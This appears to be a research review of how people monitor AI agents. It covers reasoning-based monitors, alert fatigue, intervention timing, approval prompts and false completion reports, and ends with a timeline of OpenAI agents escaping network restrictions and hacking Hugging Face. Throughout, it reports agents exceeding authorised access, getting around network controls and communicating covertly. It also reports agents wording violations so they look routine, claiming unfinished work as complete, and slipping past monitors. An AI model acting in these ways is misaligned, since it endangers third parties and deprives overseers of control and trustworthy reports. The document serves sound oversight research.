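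OpenAI chose its own tests and mostly examined its own models, although it included three from other companies. Later research by others supports the general finding. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass text through the same internal layers several times before producing the next word. Monitors that could read the reasoning did much better than those limited to the final answer. In several examples from a small model, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, more passes led to shorter final answers that no longer mentioned a cue planted in the question, even though the prompt asked for a brief explanation. The reasoning still linked the cue to the answer. These are selected illustrations, so they do not show how often this happens.

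*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise found that including an agent's reasoning improved detection when the agent stated its purpose in that reasoning but its tool calls showed no sign of it.

An action log is enough to detect some failures but not others. OpenAI's system card for Astra states that highly destructive actions are often incriminating enough for a monitor to flag without seeing the agent's reasoning. For example, a bank can raise an alert when an agent deletes its client database without knowing why the agent did it. Poor work is harder to judge from a log because the agent may have made an honest mistake or done the work badly on purpose, and the actions can look the same in both cases.

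In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyber security exercises, which the system card summarises, Astra often asked the user for permission to take certain actions, and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. A reviewer who saw only the actions might conclude that Astra had mistaken these messages for approval. In some cases, however, its reasoning showed that it had correctly identified them as automated.

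Most of these experiments used the full reasoning text, but the bank would usually receive a summary or an empty field. The three kinds of access that OpenAI compared for Astra do not include summaries. The results show what a developer can detect with its own records, but not how much a customer can detect with the records it receives.

### GPT-6 Astra and the limits of reasoning as evidence

OpenAI's *Safety overview*, published with the release of Astra in September 2026, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. In the tests behind this conclusion, which the system card describes, GPT-5.6 Sol served as the monitor and read only the reasoning, only the actions, or the full record.

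Monitors with access to the reasoning still did substantially better than those with actions alone. But monitors with only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most reasoning lengths. Monitors with the full record also did worse on Astra at most output lengths. OpenAI's production monitor for Astra reads the full record, so this affects monitoring in practice. Monitors with only the actions did better on Astra, but OpenAI does not regard all of that increase as a real improvement. In one environment, their scores rose only because Astra was worse at concealing a violation.

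Most of the decline in the reasoning scores occurs because Astra writes shorter chains of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and more often writes almost nothing, so the evidence a monitor needs may be missing. On several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer reasoning of equal length. An operator who chooses a lower reasoning setting to save time or money may therefore also reduce the record without changing any log setting. OpenAI's earlier research found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can be easier to monitor at a similar level of ability, but it uses more computing power.

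On some tests, longer reasoning did not close the gap. In a set of health questions that tested the influence of a patient's opinion, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave seemingly independent grounds for them. Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so a monitor that read only the reasoning could miss an admission in the answer. In a set of coding tasks, longer reasoning largely closed the gap, but among short chains of thought of equal length, Astra still did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes this mainly to the monitor's threshold for treating a run as suspicious, and partly to Astra's wording. Astra often described a rule-breaking workaround as normal restructuring of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described bypassing a constraint. Astra's wording made the violation harder to recognise, though OpenAI does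 not consider it proof of deliberate concealment.

At the bank, an agent's reasoning might give a sensible argument for rejecting a client but omit the decisive detail. A monitor that treated the reasoning as a full account would find nothing wrong.

Models can also change the form of their reasoning on request. OpenAI measured this with more than 13,000 tasks that pair a problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. For chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. In one example, Astra was asked not to reason about a trivia question, and it described a sunlit desk instead and still answered correctly. At least for easy questions, the written reasoning can therefore omit all of the work that produced the answer.

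OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented earlier models' weakness at such tasks as reassuring. Astra's results largely remove that reassurance for its generation of models, though they do not show that Astra misuses the ability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared control and monitorability across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the type of instruction and test. A high control score is therefore a warning sign, but it cannot replace a direct test of whether monitors can still read a model's reasoning.

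OpenAI is still investigating why control over Astra's reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. In 2025, OpenAI examined two of its large reinforcement learning runs and found that they did not materially reduce monitorability, but it warned that larger runs might. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of a looped design. They mainly feared that other companies would take the technique further until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning. OpenAI is fairly confident that Astra's design does not account for the increase in control.

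OpenAI still considers Astra better aligned with people's intentions than its predecessor. It bases this partly on a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, and partly on other alignment tests. Fewer flags can result from less misbehaviour or from a monitor that misses more of it, and an operator who tracks only the number of alerts can't tell which. For example, if the share of misbehaviour a monitor catches fell from 80% to 40%, its correct alerts would halve even if the agent behaved exactly as before.

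One partial remedy, still preliminary, is to question the model afterwards. OpenAI asked several models whether they had used a hint or done anything questionable, while their original reasoning was still in context. The questions improved monitoring, especially when the models had reasoned only briefly at first. The improvement was smaller when the monitor could read only the reply and not the new reasoning, which developers tend to hide.

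### Whether more records always help

Several experiments suggest that giving a monitor the full record can make it less accurate, even though the results above seem to support recording everything and giving all of it to the monitor. *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* found that current AI monitors often perform better with less information. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that AI models tend to become less accurate at locating the cause of a failure as the record gets longer. When a filter first picked out suspicious steps and passed on only those steps and their surrounding context, accuracy rose by an average of 11.2 percentage points for finding the responsible agent and 7.7 for finding the step.

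This is consistent with the results of Chen and colleagues, whose experiment removed a whole category of information, including the inputs that would have explained a mistake. The filter removed steps that looked irrelevant, and it could identify them only because the full record existed. A record's length may be a reason to show a monitor only part of it, but it is a poor reason to store less.

Reasoning text can also cause false alarms. In OpenAI's coding tests, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes tried a forbidden shortcut and then undid it, so the finished work was sound. The monitor still wrongly flagged some of these runs because the reasoning looked suspicious. A supervisor may want to know about such attempts, but reviewing each one takes time.

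The number of alerts grows with the number of things a monitor checks. Suppose the bank checked every tool call instead of each application as a whole, with 20 calls per application. At the same false alarm rate of 5%, it would receive about 1,000 false alarms a day instead of 50. If each took ten minutes to dismiss, dismissing them all would take staff more than 160 hours a day.

Security teams already deal with too many alerts. Srikumar and Nguyen report that security analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% of those who work in security operations centres experience burnout. In a 2025 survey of 1,855 IT and engineering professionals, reported in Cisco's *Splunk Report Shows Observability is a Business Catalyst for AI Adoption* (2025), 52% said that their teams struggle with a high volume of false alerts. Overworked reviewers begin to dismiss alerts quickly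 and can then miss a real failure, even when the system recorded and flagged it correctly.

Alerts about agents may also be harder to judge than ordinary security alerts. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that when a monitor flags the bank's agent for a possible compliance violation, the reviewer has to decide whether the agent made a defensible judgement or discriminated against the client. The reviewer needs to know banking rules as well as how to sort alerts, and also needs the client's file, which the bank may have closed to alert reviewers.

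Cost also limits monitoring. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all outside use of Astra that involves tools, and acknowledges a "significant compute cost". Anthropic at first found that classifiers checking a model's output in real time could add more than 20% to the cost of running it. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, Anthropic later reduced this to about 1% by running a cheap check on everything and a more expensive one only on what looked risky. The second check never examines what the first lets through, so the overall hit rate can't exceed that of the first check.

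### What companies report about their own monitoring

In October 2026, the software company Splunk published a survey of 2,050 IT and engineering professionals in ten countries. According to *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026), 85% consider it important to detect answers that a model has made up, but only 58% say they reliably catch them. About half said their monitoring tools were not built for AI.

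Splunk sells monitoring software and belongs to Cisco, so both companies benefit if customers believe they cannot see enough of what their systems are doing. IT-Online's *Avoid the hidden costs of AI agents* (2026) quotes a Splunk manager who calls observability (the ability to understand a system from its logs and telemetry) "the essential bridge" to confidence in agents. This commercial interest is a reason to treat the 27-percentage-point gap with caution.

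The 58% may still be too high, because it is a self-assessment. Nobody tested whether these companies catch invented answers, and people cannot count failures they never noticed, so the survey is better evidence of companies' confidence than of how much they detect. IT-Online also reports that 56% of respondents cannot measure things such as the quality of a model's responses. If the same people answered both questions, at least one in seven claimed to be effective at seeing invented answers and also said they could not measure quality.

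Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* shows that the way organisations assign responsibility can hinder oversight, as can missing records. Among respondents, 38% said their organisation had not clearly decided who is responsible for monitoring AI, and 42% said the main difficulty was that the responsibility lay with a different team.

Pogorelec gives the example of an agent stuck in a loop, calling an internal system thousands of times a minute. The engineers see a performance problem, while the security team sees what looks like an attack. The telemetry is complete, but if each team assumes the other is responsible for the agent, the agent keeps running.

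## Status reports and the ability to intervene in time

A delayed record may still help a later investigation, but to stop a running agent, a supervisor needs the information before the harm is done. Five kinds of status channel can provide this information in time, and delay, shortening or redaction affects each differently.

### Five kinds of status channel

**Progress summaries** show how far the agent has got. At the bank, a summary might read "212 applications processed, 9 rejected, 3 waiting for documents". If it arrives late, staff act on a situation that has already changed. If someone shortens it to "212 applications processed", it leaves out the exceptions, which a supervisor most needs to see. If the bank removes clients' names for privacy, staff still know that the agent rejected 9 applications but have to open another system to find out whose.

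**Heartbeats** are short signals that the harness sends at regular intervals to show that the agent is still running. They contain almost nothing that could be cut, so the main problem is delay. If an alarm goes off after three missed signals, staff learn of a crash about three minutes later when signals are sent every minute, but about three hours later when they are sent every hour.

A heartbeat does not show that the agent is making progress. The looping agent in Pogorelec's example could have sent every heartbeat on time. Users often have to judge progress themselves. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), 17% of users' interruptions of Claude Code happened because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Including a count of completed steps in each heartbeat would help people distinguish a slow agent from a stuck one.

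**Error messages** report that a step failed and, ideally, why. Agents often look for a workaround after an error, so a late message may reach the supervisor after the agent has tried something worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case where an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check blocked the attempt.

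A message shortened to "upload failed" does not show whether the disk was full or permission was refused. Redaction can also hide the cause of a failure, because error messages may quote the input that led to it. The bank's staff could not tell from "No match for [name removed]" that the agent had swapped a client's first and last names.

**Approval requests** make the agent wait for a person's answer. A late request only delays the work, as long as the harness blocks the action until the person answers. Missing detail is more dangerous. Suppose the bank's privacy filter masks personal data in every message, so that an employee sees "Send [document] to [recipient]?" Sending the document is legitimate if the recipient is the client and a data breach if the recipient is a stranger, but the employee cannot tell which. Refusing every such request would stop the work, so the employee will probably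 approve them all. If one of them leads to a breach, the bank's records will show that a person authorised it.

**Stop controls** send a person's instruction to the agent and should return a confirmation. The agent keeps acting while the instruction is delayed. On some platforms in the AI Agent Index, the only control stops every agent at once, so staff may hesitate to use it over one doubtful case. The confirmation should list the tool calls that were in progress. Otherwise, staff may believe they stopped a payment that the payment system had already accepted.

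### The timing condition

A supervisor can prevent a harm only if

*reporting delay + time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time to harm*

where both sides start from the agent's first visible step towards the harm.

The reporting delay ends when a message reaches a person's screen or phone, but how soon they notice it depends on what else they have to do. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* describes central monitoring stations that show dozens of measurements for several patients at once. According to the review, an emergency nearby can take up all of the staff's attention and leave a whole unit unmonitored.

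The time needed to decide depends largely on what the message contains, since someone who receives a masked message may first have to find a colleague with access to the original. The time needed to stop the agent can extend well past the press of the stop button, because actions already under way may still take effect.

OpenAI has published target times for part of this process. In July 2026, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cyber security test. In its August technical report on the incident, OpenAI wrote that its monitoring system should notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is "surfaced". If the teams that receive the alert cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

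The two targets add up to an hour, but they leave out part of the left side of the condition. The hour starts when the activity surfaces, which may be long after the agent acted, and there is no target for how long the pause itself takes. In August, OpenAI was still developing tools to halt evaluations by type of workload, agent or task, and a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answered the alert.

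### Harm over hours and harm in seconds

The break-in's timeline can be used to test these targets. On 11 July, an agent uploaded a specially crafted dataset to Hugging Face at 04:35 UTC. Three minutes later, a Hugging Face server opened the file and returned confidential configuration data. At 05:04, credentials for Hugging Face's systems appeared on a message board the agents shared, and at 16:07 an agent ran its first command on a Hugging Face server.

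If a monitor had flagged the upload at once and the pause had taken effect immediately, OpenAI's staff would have stopped the activity by 05:35. That was more than ten hours before the first command, but too late to prevent the disclosure or the sharing of credentials. Because other agents could read the message board, staff would have had to pause them as well as the agent that made the upload.

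If nothing flagged the upload and staff first learned of it from a summary sent every six hours, they would wait up to six hours for the summary, or three on average. The hour for notification and decision would follow, bringing the total to between one and seven hours.

| Harm after the upload | Time to harm | Flagged at once (total of 1 hour) | Reported in a six-hourly summary (total of 1 to 7 hours) |
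|---|---|---|---|
| First command on a Hugging Face server | 11 h 32 min | In time, with 10 h 32 min to spare | In time, with at least 4 h 32 min to spare |
| Credentials shared with other agents | 29 min | Too late by 31 min | Too late by 31 min to 6 h 31 min |
| Confidential data disclosed | 3 min | Too late by 57 min | Too late by 57 min to 6 h 57 min |

The remaining four and a half hours could easily be lost. If the upload were missing from the first summary and appeared only in the next one, the total could reach 13 hours, and the agent might run its command before anyone intervened.

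A single irreversible action, such as a payment to a fraudster, may cause harm within a few seconds. A report sent afterwards cannot meet the condition, even if it arrives instantly, because people need longer than that to decide. The bank has to require approval before the payment or lengthen the time to harm. If it held every outgoing payment for two hours, a one-hour response would leave an hour to spare. If staff relied on summaries sent every six hours, the bank would have to hold payments for more than seven hours.

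Approval in advance is practical only if few actions need it. Anthropic studied nearly a million tool calls on its public API and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the bank's agent makes 20 calls for each of 1,000 applications a day, 160 calls would need approval at that rate, instead of all 20,000. The bank's real share could be much higher, since software engineering made up nearly half of the calls in the sample. Claude also classified the calls, often without knowing what the customer's wider system did with the result.

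### How people use approvals and interruptions

An approval request is a safeguard only if someone reads it properly. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most of the requests are probably for harmless commands, so the 97% approval rate alone does not show that users are careless.

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew it only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

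Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only 6 that auto mode had allowed, so the two together would have blocked 943 and missed 110. Anthropic has an interest in this result, as it made auto mode the default on several of its plans in August 2026. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. However, low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline over a session, since the stakes stayed the same. For major changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the actions themselves.

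Many users had already cut down the number of permission requests. By June 2026, about 48% of active command-line users had set rules broad enough to let Claude run practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests.

Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work to find out which ones Anthropic's auto mode missed. Anthropic then strengthened the check, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public and what state its files were in. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Uploading code to a colleague's private repository may be routine, but the same command could leak trade secrets if the repository is public. A human approver also needs to know the destination, although Anthropic did not test how people judge requests that hide it.

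As users of Claude Code gain experience, they approve fewer actions individually and interrupt Claude more often. In data from late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic found that newer users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (the work Claude does between starting and stopping) that users interrupted rose from 5% to around 9%. Anthropic thinks users stop checking each step and watch for trouble instead. The figures fit that explanation, but interruptions may also rise because experienced users attempt harder tasks that go wrong more often.

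This change makes the timing condition more important because an interruption, unlike an approval request, has to arrive before the harm. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile was about 45 minutes. A response that took an hour would come after nearly every turn had ended, so in practice only a user who was watching could interrupt.

Claude also stops on its own initiative, and it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In a sample of these stops, 35% were to offer a choice of approaches and 11% were to get approval or confirmation. These stops give the supervisor extra chances to intervene, but only when Claude detects its own uncertainty.

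### How much a system should disclose to its supervisor

Researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have tested how much an automated system should show the person supervising it. Many of their experiments use the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, or SAT, which has three levels. At Level 1 the system shows its goals and current actions, at Level 2 its reasoning, and at Level 3 its predicted outcomes. For the bank's agent, these might be "checking credit history", "because the declared income is unusually high" and "account opens at 14:00 if the check passes". A supervisor could also use the Level 3 information to see how much time is left to intervene.

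van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments, of which eight used SAT. More disclosure generally improved people's understanding of the situation and their performance when they had to judge proposals or supervise a system and step in. Only two of the experiments found a higher mental workload. Results were mixed when participants merely watched, as an employee at the bank might watch a dashboard. Twelve of the studies used students or other non-experts, and some had as few as ten participants.

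Three of the reviewed experiments, which Skraaning and Jamieson ran with licensed nuclear plant operators, show that the kind of information matters. Telling the operators which equipment had failed did not improve their awareness of the situation. When they were also told why it had failed, they rated their awareness higher, though the questionnaire may partly measure confidence. In the third experiment, added displays showed everything an automated system was doing across the plant. The operators performed no better overall, detected fewer deviations and checked the system's information less often. These results are a reason to include the cause in an error message and to doubt that a fuller dashboard will always improve supervision.

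Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) later measured misplaced trust directly in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. They asked 131 students to choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. A program recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time. In every mission, the students saw how the program weighted the vehicles' capabilities, and in half of them they also saw its calculations, the environmental factors it used and the effects it predicted.

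| Average result | Less disclosure | More disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The students decided faster and trusted the program more when it disclosed more, but they were no better at rejecting bad advice. They still accepted about seven of the 25 wrong recommendations in each set of 100 missions. The fuller display contained evidence of the mistakes, such as the absence of a factor that appeared on the map, but the students had to compare the display with the map to notice it.

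Half of the students also saw the program's confidence level. This had no overall effect on their accuracy, but it affected which mistakes they made. They rejected 74% of the wrong advice when the confidence level was "somewhat" confident and only 64% when it was "highly" confident. A status report that expresses certainty may therefore discourage people from checking for errors.

People may also check less when a system has a good record. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* compared two levels of disclosure for both more and less reliable advice. According to Tatasciore and colleagues' summary, more disclosure helped participants reject wrong advice from the less reliable system, but not from the more reliable one. An agent at the bank that makes a serious mistake in 1% of applications would be far more reliable than the program in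 the 2024 study, so its supervisors might be even less alert.

One possible compromise is to send a short report and let the supervisor open the details when needed. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested this in two studies, the first with 73 students, in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*. Participants chose the fuller display for 41% of missions. They chose it more often when a mission seemed difficult, but not when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. In these studies, neither letting participants choose nor showing everyone the fuller display improved accuracy, although a combined analysis of the group's experiments found that more disclosure improved accuracy on average. For the bank, this suggests that a "show details" button is not enough for high-risk decisions, because staff may not press it when a mistake would be most serious.

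In all of these experiments, the display accurately showed a program's calculations, including its mistakes. AI agents often describe their work less reliably.

### False reports of success

*MCAIR* (2026) defines a false report of completion by comparing two values. For an instruction *x*, φ_exec(*x*, τ) is 1 if the record of the run, τ, supports the conclusion that the agent completed the task, and 0 if it does not. φ_report(*x*, *R*) is 1 if the final report, *R*, claims or strongly implies completion. The report is faithful if

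φ_exec(*x*, τ) = φ_report(*x*, *R*)

so an honest admission of failure counts as faithful. The report is false if φ_report is 1 and φ_exec is 0. In the opposite case, the agent has finished the task without claiming to, which may waste a supervisor's time but does not hide unfinished work. Without a usable τ, nobody can calculate φ_exec.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* tested twelve models in 1,140 completed runs on five file-review tasks, such as a security audit and a review of mathematical proofs. The agents left at least one file unread in 774 runs. They explicitly claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs, did not mention the gap in 213, and admitted it in 152.

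These counts show that a reassuring report was weak evidence of a complete run. Before reading any report, a supervisor would have known only that 68% of the runs were incomplete. Assuming that agents that opened every file reported no gaps, 988 reports had no admitted gap, and 622 of them (63%) came from incomplete runs. Reading such a report would have lowered the supervisor's estimate of the chance that the run was incomplete by only five percentage points.

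Agents that wrongly claimed a full review missed 58% of the planted faults, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. In a further experiment with six of the models, the researchers required the main agent to share the work with other agents. The agents then opened every file more often, but they still did not disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of incomplete reviews, depending on the model.

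The paper suggests, but did not test, that training may encourage this, because a grader who sees only the final report can prefer a convincing claim of completion to an honest admission of failure. OpenAI had earlier tried to reduce false claims in its o3 model by rewarding it for admitting failure on impossible tasks. Its later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. METR, which evaluates AI models, has also documented agents inventing or misrepresenting accomplishments, and found more cheating on its hardest tasks.

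The researchers designed these tests to reveal the problem, using long, demanding reviews, so the rates should be lower in simpler work. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations and judged the agent's success by the final state of a database. Agents failed in 1,730 conversations and claimed success in 616 of these, for instance by telling a customer about a refund that did not exist. If agents also claimed success whenever they succeeded, about 7% of their claims of success were false. The share of failures that agents presented as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason about why an action should have worked without checking whether it had.

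### Checking a report against independent evidence

A self-report is weak evidence because the same model produces the work and the account of it. An agent that wrongly believes it has verified a client's identity will report in good faith that it has done so. If asked to confirm this, it may repeat the mistake unless the question leads it to check the client's file again.

Some status fields contain no information about success. In a second set of tests that Advani examined, two of the four agent designs always recorded "success" when they finished, whatever the outcome. On a dashboard, their records would look the same as a long series of successful runs.

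An agent's account can also mislead a second AI model that reads it. In the customer-service conversations, five models did little better than chance at distinguishing false successes from real ones, even with a full description of the task. They tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the task was complete, and the best result came from a model that did not see that message.

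Agents falsely claimed success far less often where someone else could check the result. In the airline and retail conversations, only the agent could change the system, and it claimed success in 45% to 48% of failures. In the telecoms conversations, the simulated customer could check independently whether the service worked, and the agent claimed success in 3% of failures. Advani warns that the customer's checks may not explain the whole difference, because only one of the three settings included them and it also differed from the others in other ways.

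Restricted logs can make it impossible to check some of an agent's claims. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* counted a file as opened only if a line unique to that file appeared in the output of one of the agent's tools; a file name or a command was not enough. Claude Code's default telemetry leaves out tool outputs, so an operator could not repeat this test from those records. A bank whose agent runs credit checks could still compare the number of checks the agent reported with the number the credit bureau billed. This comparison needs no client data, but it would not reveal that the agent had looked up the wrong person.

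## What OpenAI's monitoring showed before and after the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI staff noticed agents getting around their restrictions more than six weeks before the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026. OpenAI's technical report times many of the events to the minute, so readers can compare what the company had on record at each point with what its staff knew and did.

Much of the activity passed through Artifactory, a program that stores software packages. OpenAI ran its own copy so that agents without internet access could install packages. OpenAI wanted most agents to work alone, but some discovered that they could use Artifactory to leave each other messages and reach the internet.

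| Date (2026) | Signal | Who noticed it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Messages between agents, and internet access without permission | An internal team | OpenAI describes none |
| 27 June | Agents scanning the research network | A monitoring tool, then on-call staff | Staff found the message board but advised that the run could continue |
| 5 July | Artifactory outage and signs of a takeover | Monitoring systems, then incident responders | They rebuilt Artifactory, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
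| 16 July | Hugging Face's public disclosure of an intrusion | OpenAI, as a customer | It asked the next day whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Unusual requests involving Artifactory identities | A monitoring tool, then incident responders | They began stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Responders at both companies | They connected the two investigations |

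### Warnings before the intrusion

On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a file it could not find. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through Artifactory, partly by using information from such notes. An internal team, which OpenAI does not identify, noticed both kinds of activity around that time.

This was probably the most valuable warning, because the research model that later led the intrusion was trained while the message board was open. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, became more common during one of the model's training runs. If staff had closed the board in May, the model might have had fewer chances to learn this behaviour.

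The alert on 27 June was about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to a run of ExploitGym, an evaluation that tests whether a model can exploit security flaws. They also found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not have to stop, and OpenAI does not explain why. The staff may have thought the scanning was part of the test, since a test of hacking skills is bound to produce activity that looks like hacking.

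Agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the day before. OpenAI reports finding evidence of this only on 5 July, after the agents had used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working. Responders found an unauthorised user account and other changes that suggested a takeover. They took Artifactory offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. On 6 July, OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory.

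These were reasonable steps against a flaw in a server. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise that a message board existed or understand what the agents' communication meant, although OpenAI's responders had identified the board eight days earlier. The rebuild cleared the board only as a side effect.

Less than 12 hours after the rebuilt Artifactory came online, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. This was one more warning sign before the evaluations resumed on 7 July. An attempt just after midnight UTC on 8 July succeeded, and by 16:01 that day agents had a new message board. OpenAI's timeline shows no alert for any of these events.

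### The intrusion and Hugging Face's account

On 9 July, agents broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI lists no alert from its own monitoring during these days.

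Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without naming an attacker. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data.

By then, agents had discussed the attack openly in their reasoning. One had written that it was "attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope". Searching the evaluation transcripts for Hugging Face's name would probably have revealed the connection, but nobody at OpenAI appears to have suspected those runs.

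Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction on 27 July. Adrien Carreira, an employee who helped write it, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", noting that it had sent every destructive command to cloud services in a mode that only simulates the result (Fortune, 2026). This is good evidence of caution, but only for those commands. According to OpenAI, agents also changed one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, although the change never reached the company's live software.

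Hugging Face's records also left some questions open. A log can show which system sent a request without showing who set that system up. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes several corrections to Hugging Face's account, including how long the campaign lasted and which outside parties took part. For instance, Hugging Face clarified that the maintainers of ExploitGym had no role in OpenAI's use of the evaluation.

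Hugging Face also had difficulty analysing the attack. According to SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, it said safety restrictions kept it from using commercially available models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it used another company's model. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure before an incident, in a July statement quoted by The Western Journal's *OpenAI Program Escaped, Went on Hacking Spree, Exposed Other Company’s Confidential Info*. This would avoid such refusals and keep the attacker's data and any credentials inside the organisation. In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, thezvi objects that Hugging Face had not applied in advance to OpenAI's and Anthropic's trusted access programmes.

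### The alert of 19 July and the matching credentials

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving identities in Artifactory. Agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems, in a chain of events that the company describes as separate from the one that led to Hugging Face. Without this second attack, OpenAI might have learned of its role in the Hugging Face intrusion only from Hugging Face.

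Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. By then, agents had read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. OpenAI dates this to 14:43. If staff had met the company's current one-hour target, they would have decided on a pause more than an hour and a half before the agents read the secrets.

The agents had been keeping stolen data in a user's account on an outside storage service. OpenAI removed these files from public view and preserved them, and on 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among them. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the intrusion. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, identifies this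 exchange as how OpenAI learned that it was responsible for the intrusion.

The credentials alone showed only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. Hugging Face then reported that it had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account. OpenAI told Hugging Face that its own agents were probably responsible, and made this public on 21 July.

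By chance, the stolen credentials appeared in both companies' records and could be used to match them. Hugging Face could see what the intruder had done, and OpenAI had the intruder's reasoning, but neither could explain the incident alone. If OpenAI's responders had deleted the stored files without keeping copies, they would have lost the evidence that first connected the two investigations.

### Missing records and unused records

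The longest delays occurred because OpenAI had records that it did not check at the time. Before the incident, automated monitors read the chains of thought in many of its large training runs and in most internal use of coding agents. They did not run on the evaluations behind the intrusion because, according to OpenAI's technical report, monitoring had focused on coding rather than on research workloads. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning, actions and final outputs of millions of past runs.

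In July, before OpenAI published its report, thezvi called this "a total lack of oversight" and argued that OpenAI "just didn't look". That is a fair criticism of how OpenAI monitored the agents' reasoning, but it is too strong for the infrastructure monitoring, which raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July that staff investigated.

Shared credentials, by contrast, did limit the available information. Many research workloads logged in to Artifactory with the same credential, by design, so a log entry did not show which run made the request. This would have made it harder to identify the agents responsible, though OpenAI does not say so. The staff who investigated the June alert could still trace the activity to an evaluation.

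OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads after the July outage, but the agents built their next message board with requests that needed no login. A log of those requests would have had even less information about who sent them.

Uneven monitoring of the infrastructure probably involved both problems. OpenAI is now establishing a common baseline of monitoring across its research environments and adding sensors to the machines that run them, which implies that some environments had recorded less than others. Some useful signals did exist, however. On 9 July, for example, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then found a way around them. An alert on the blocked attempt could have drawn attention to the run two days before the first disclosure of Hugging Face's data. OpenAI now plans to raise alerts for both failed and successful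 attempts to get around its network restrictions.

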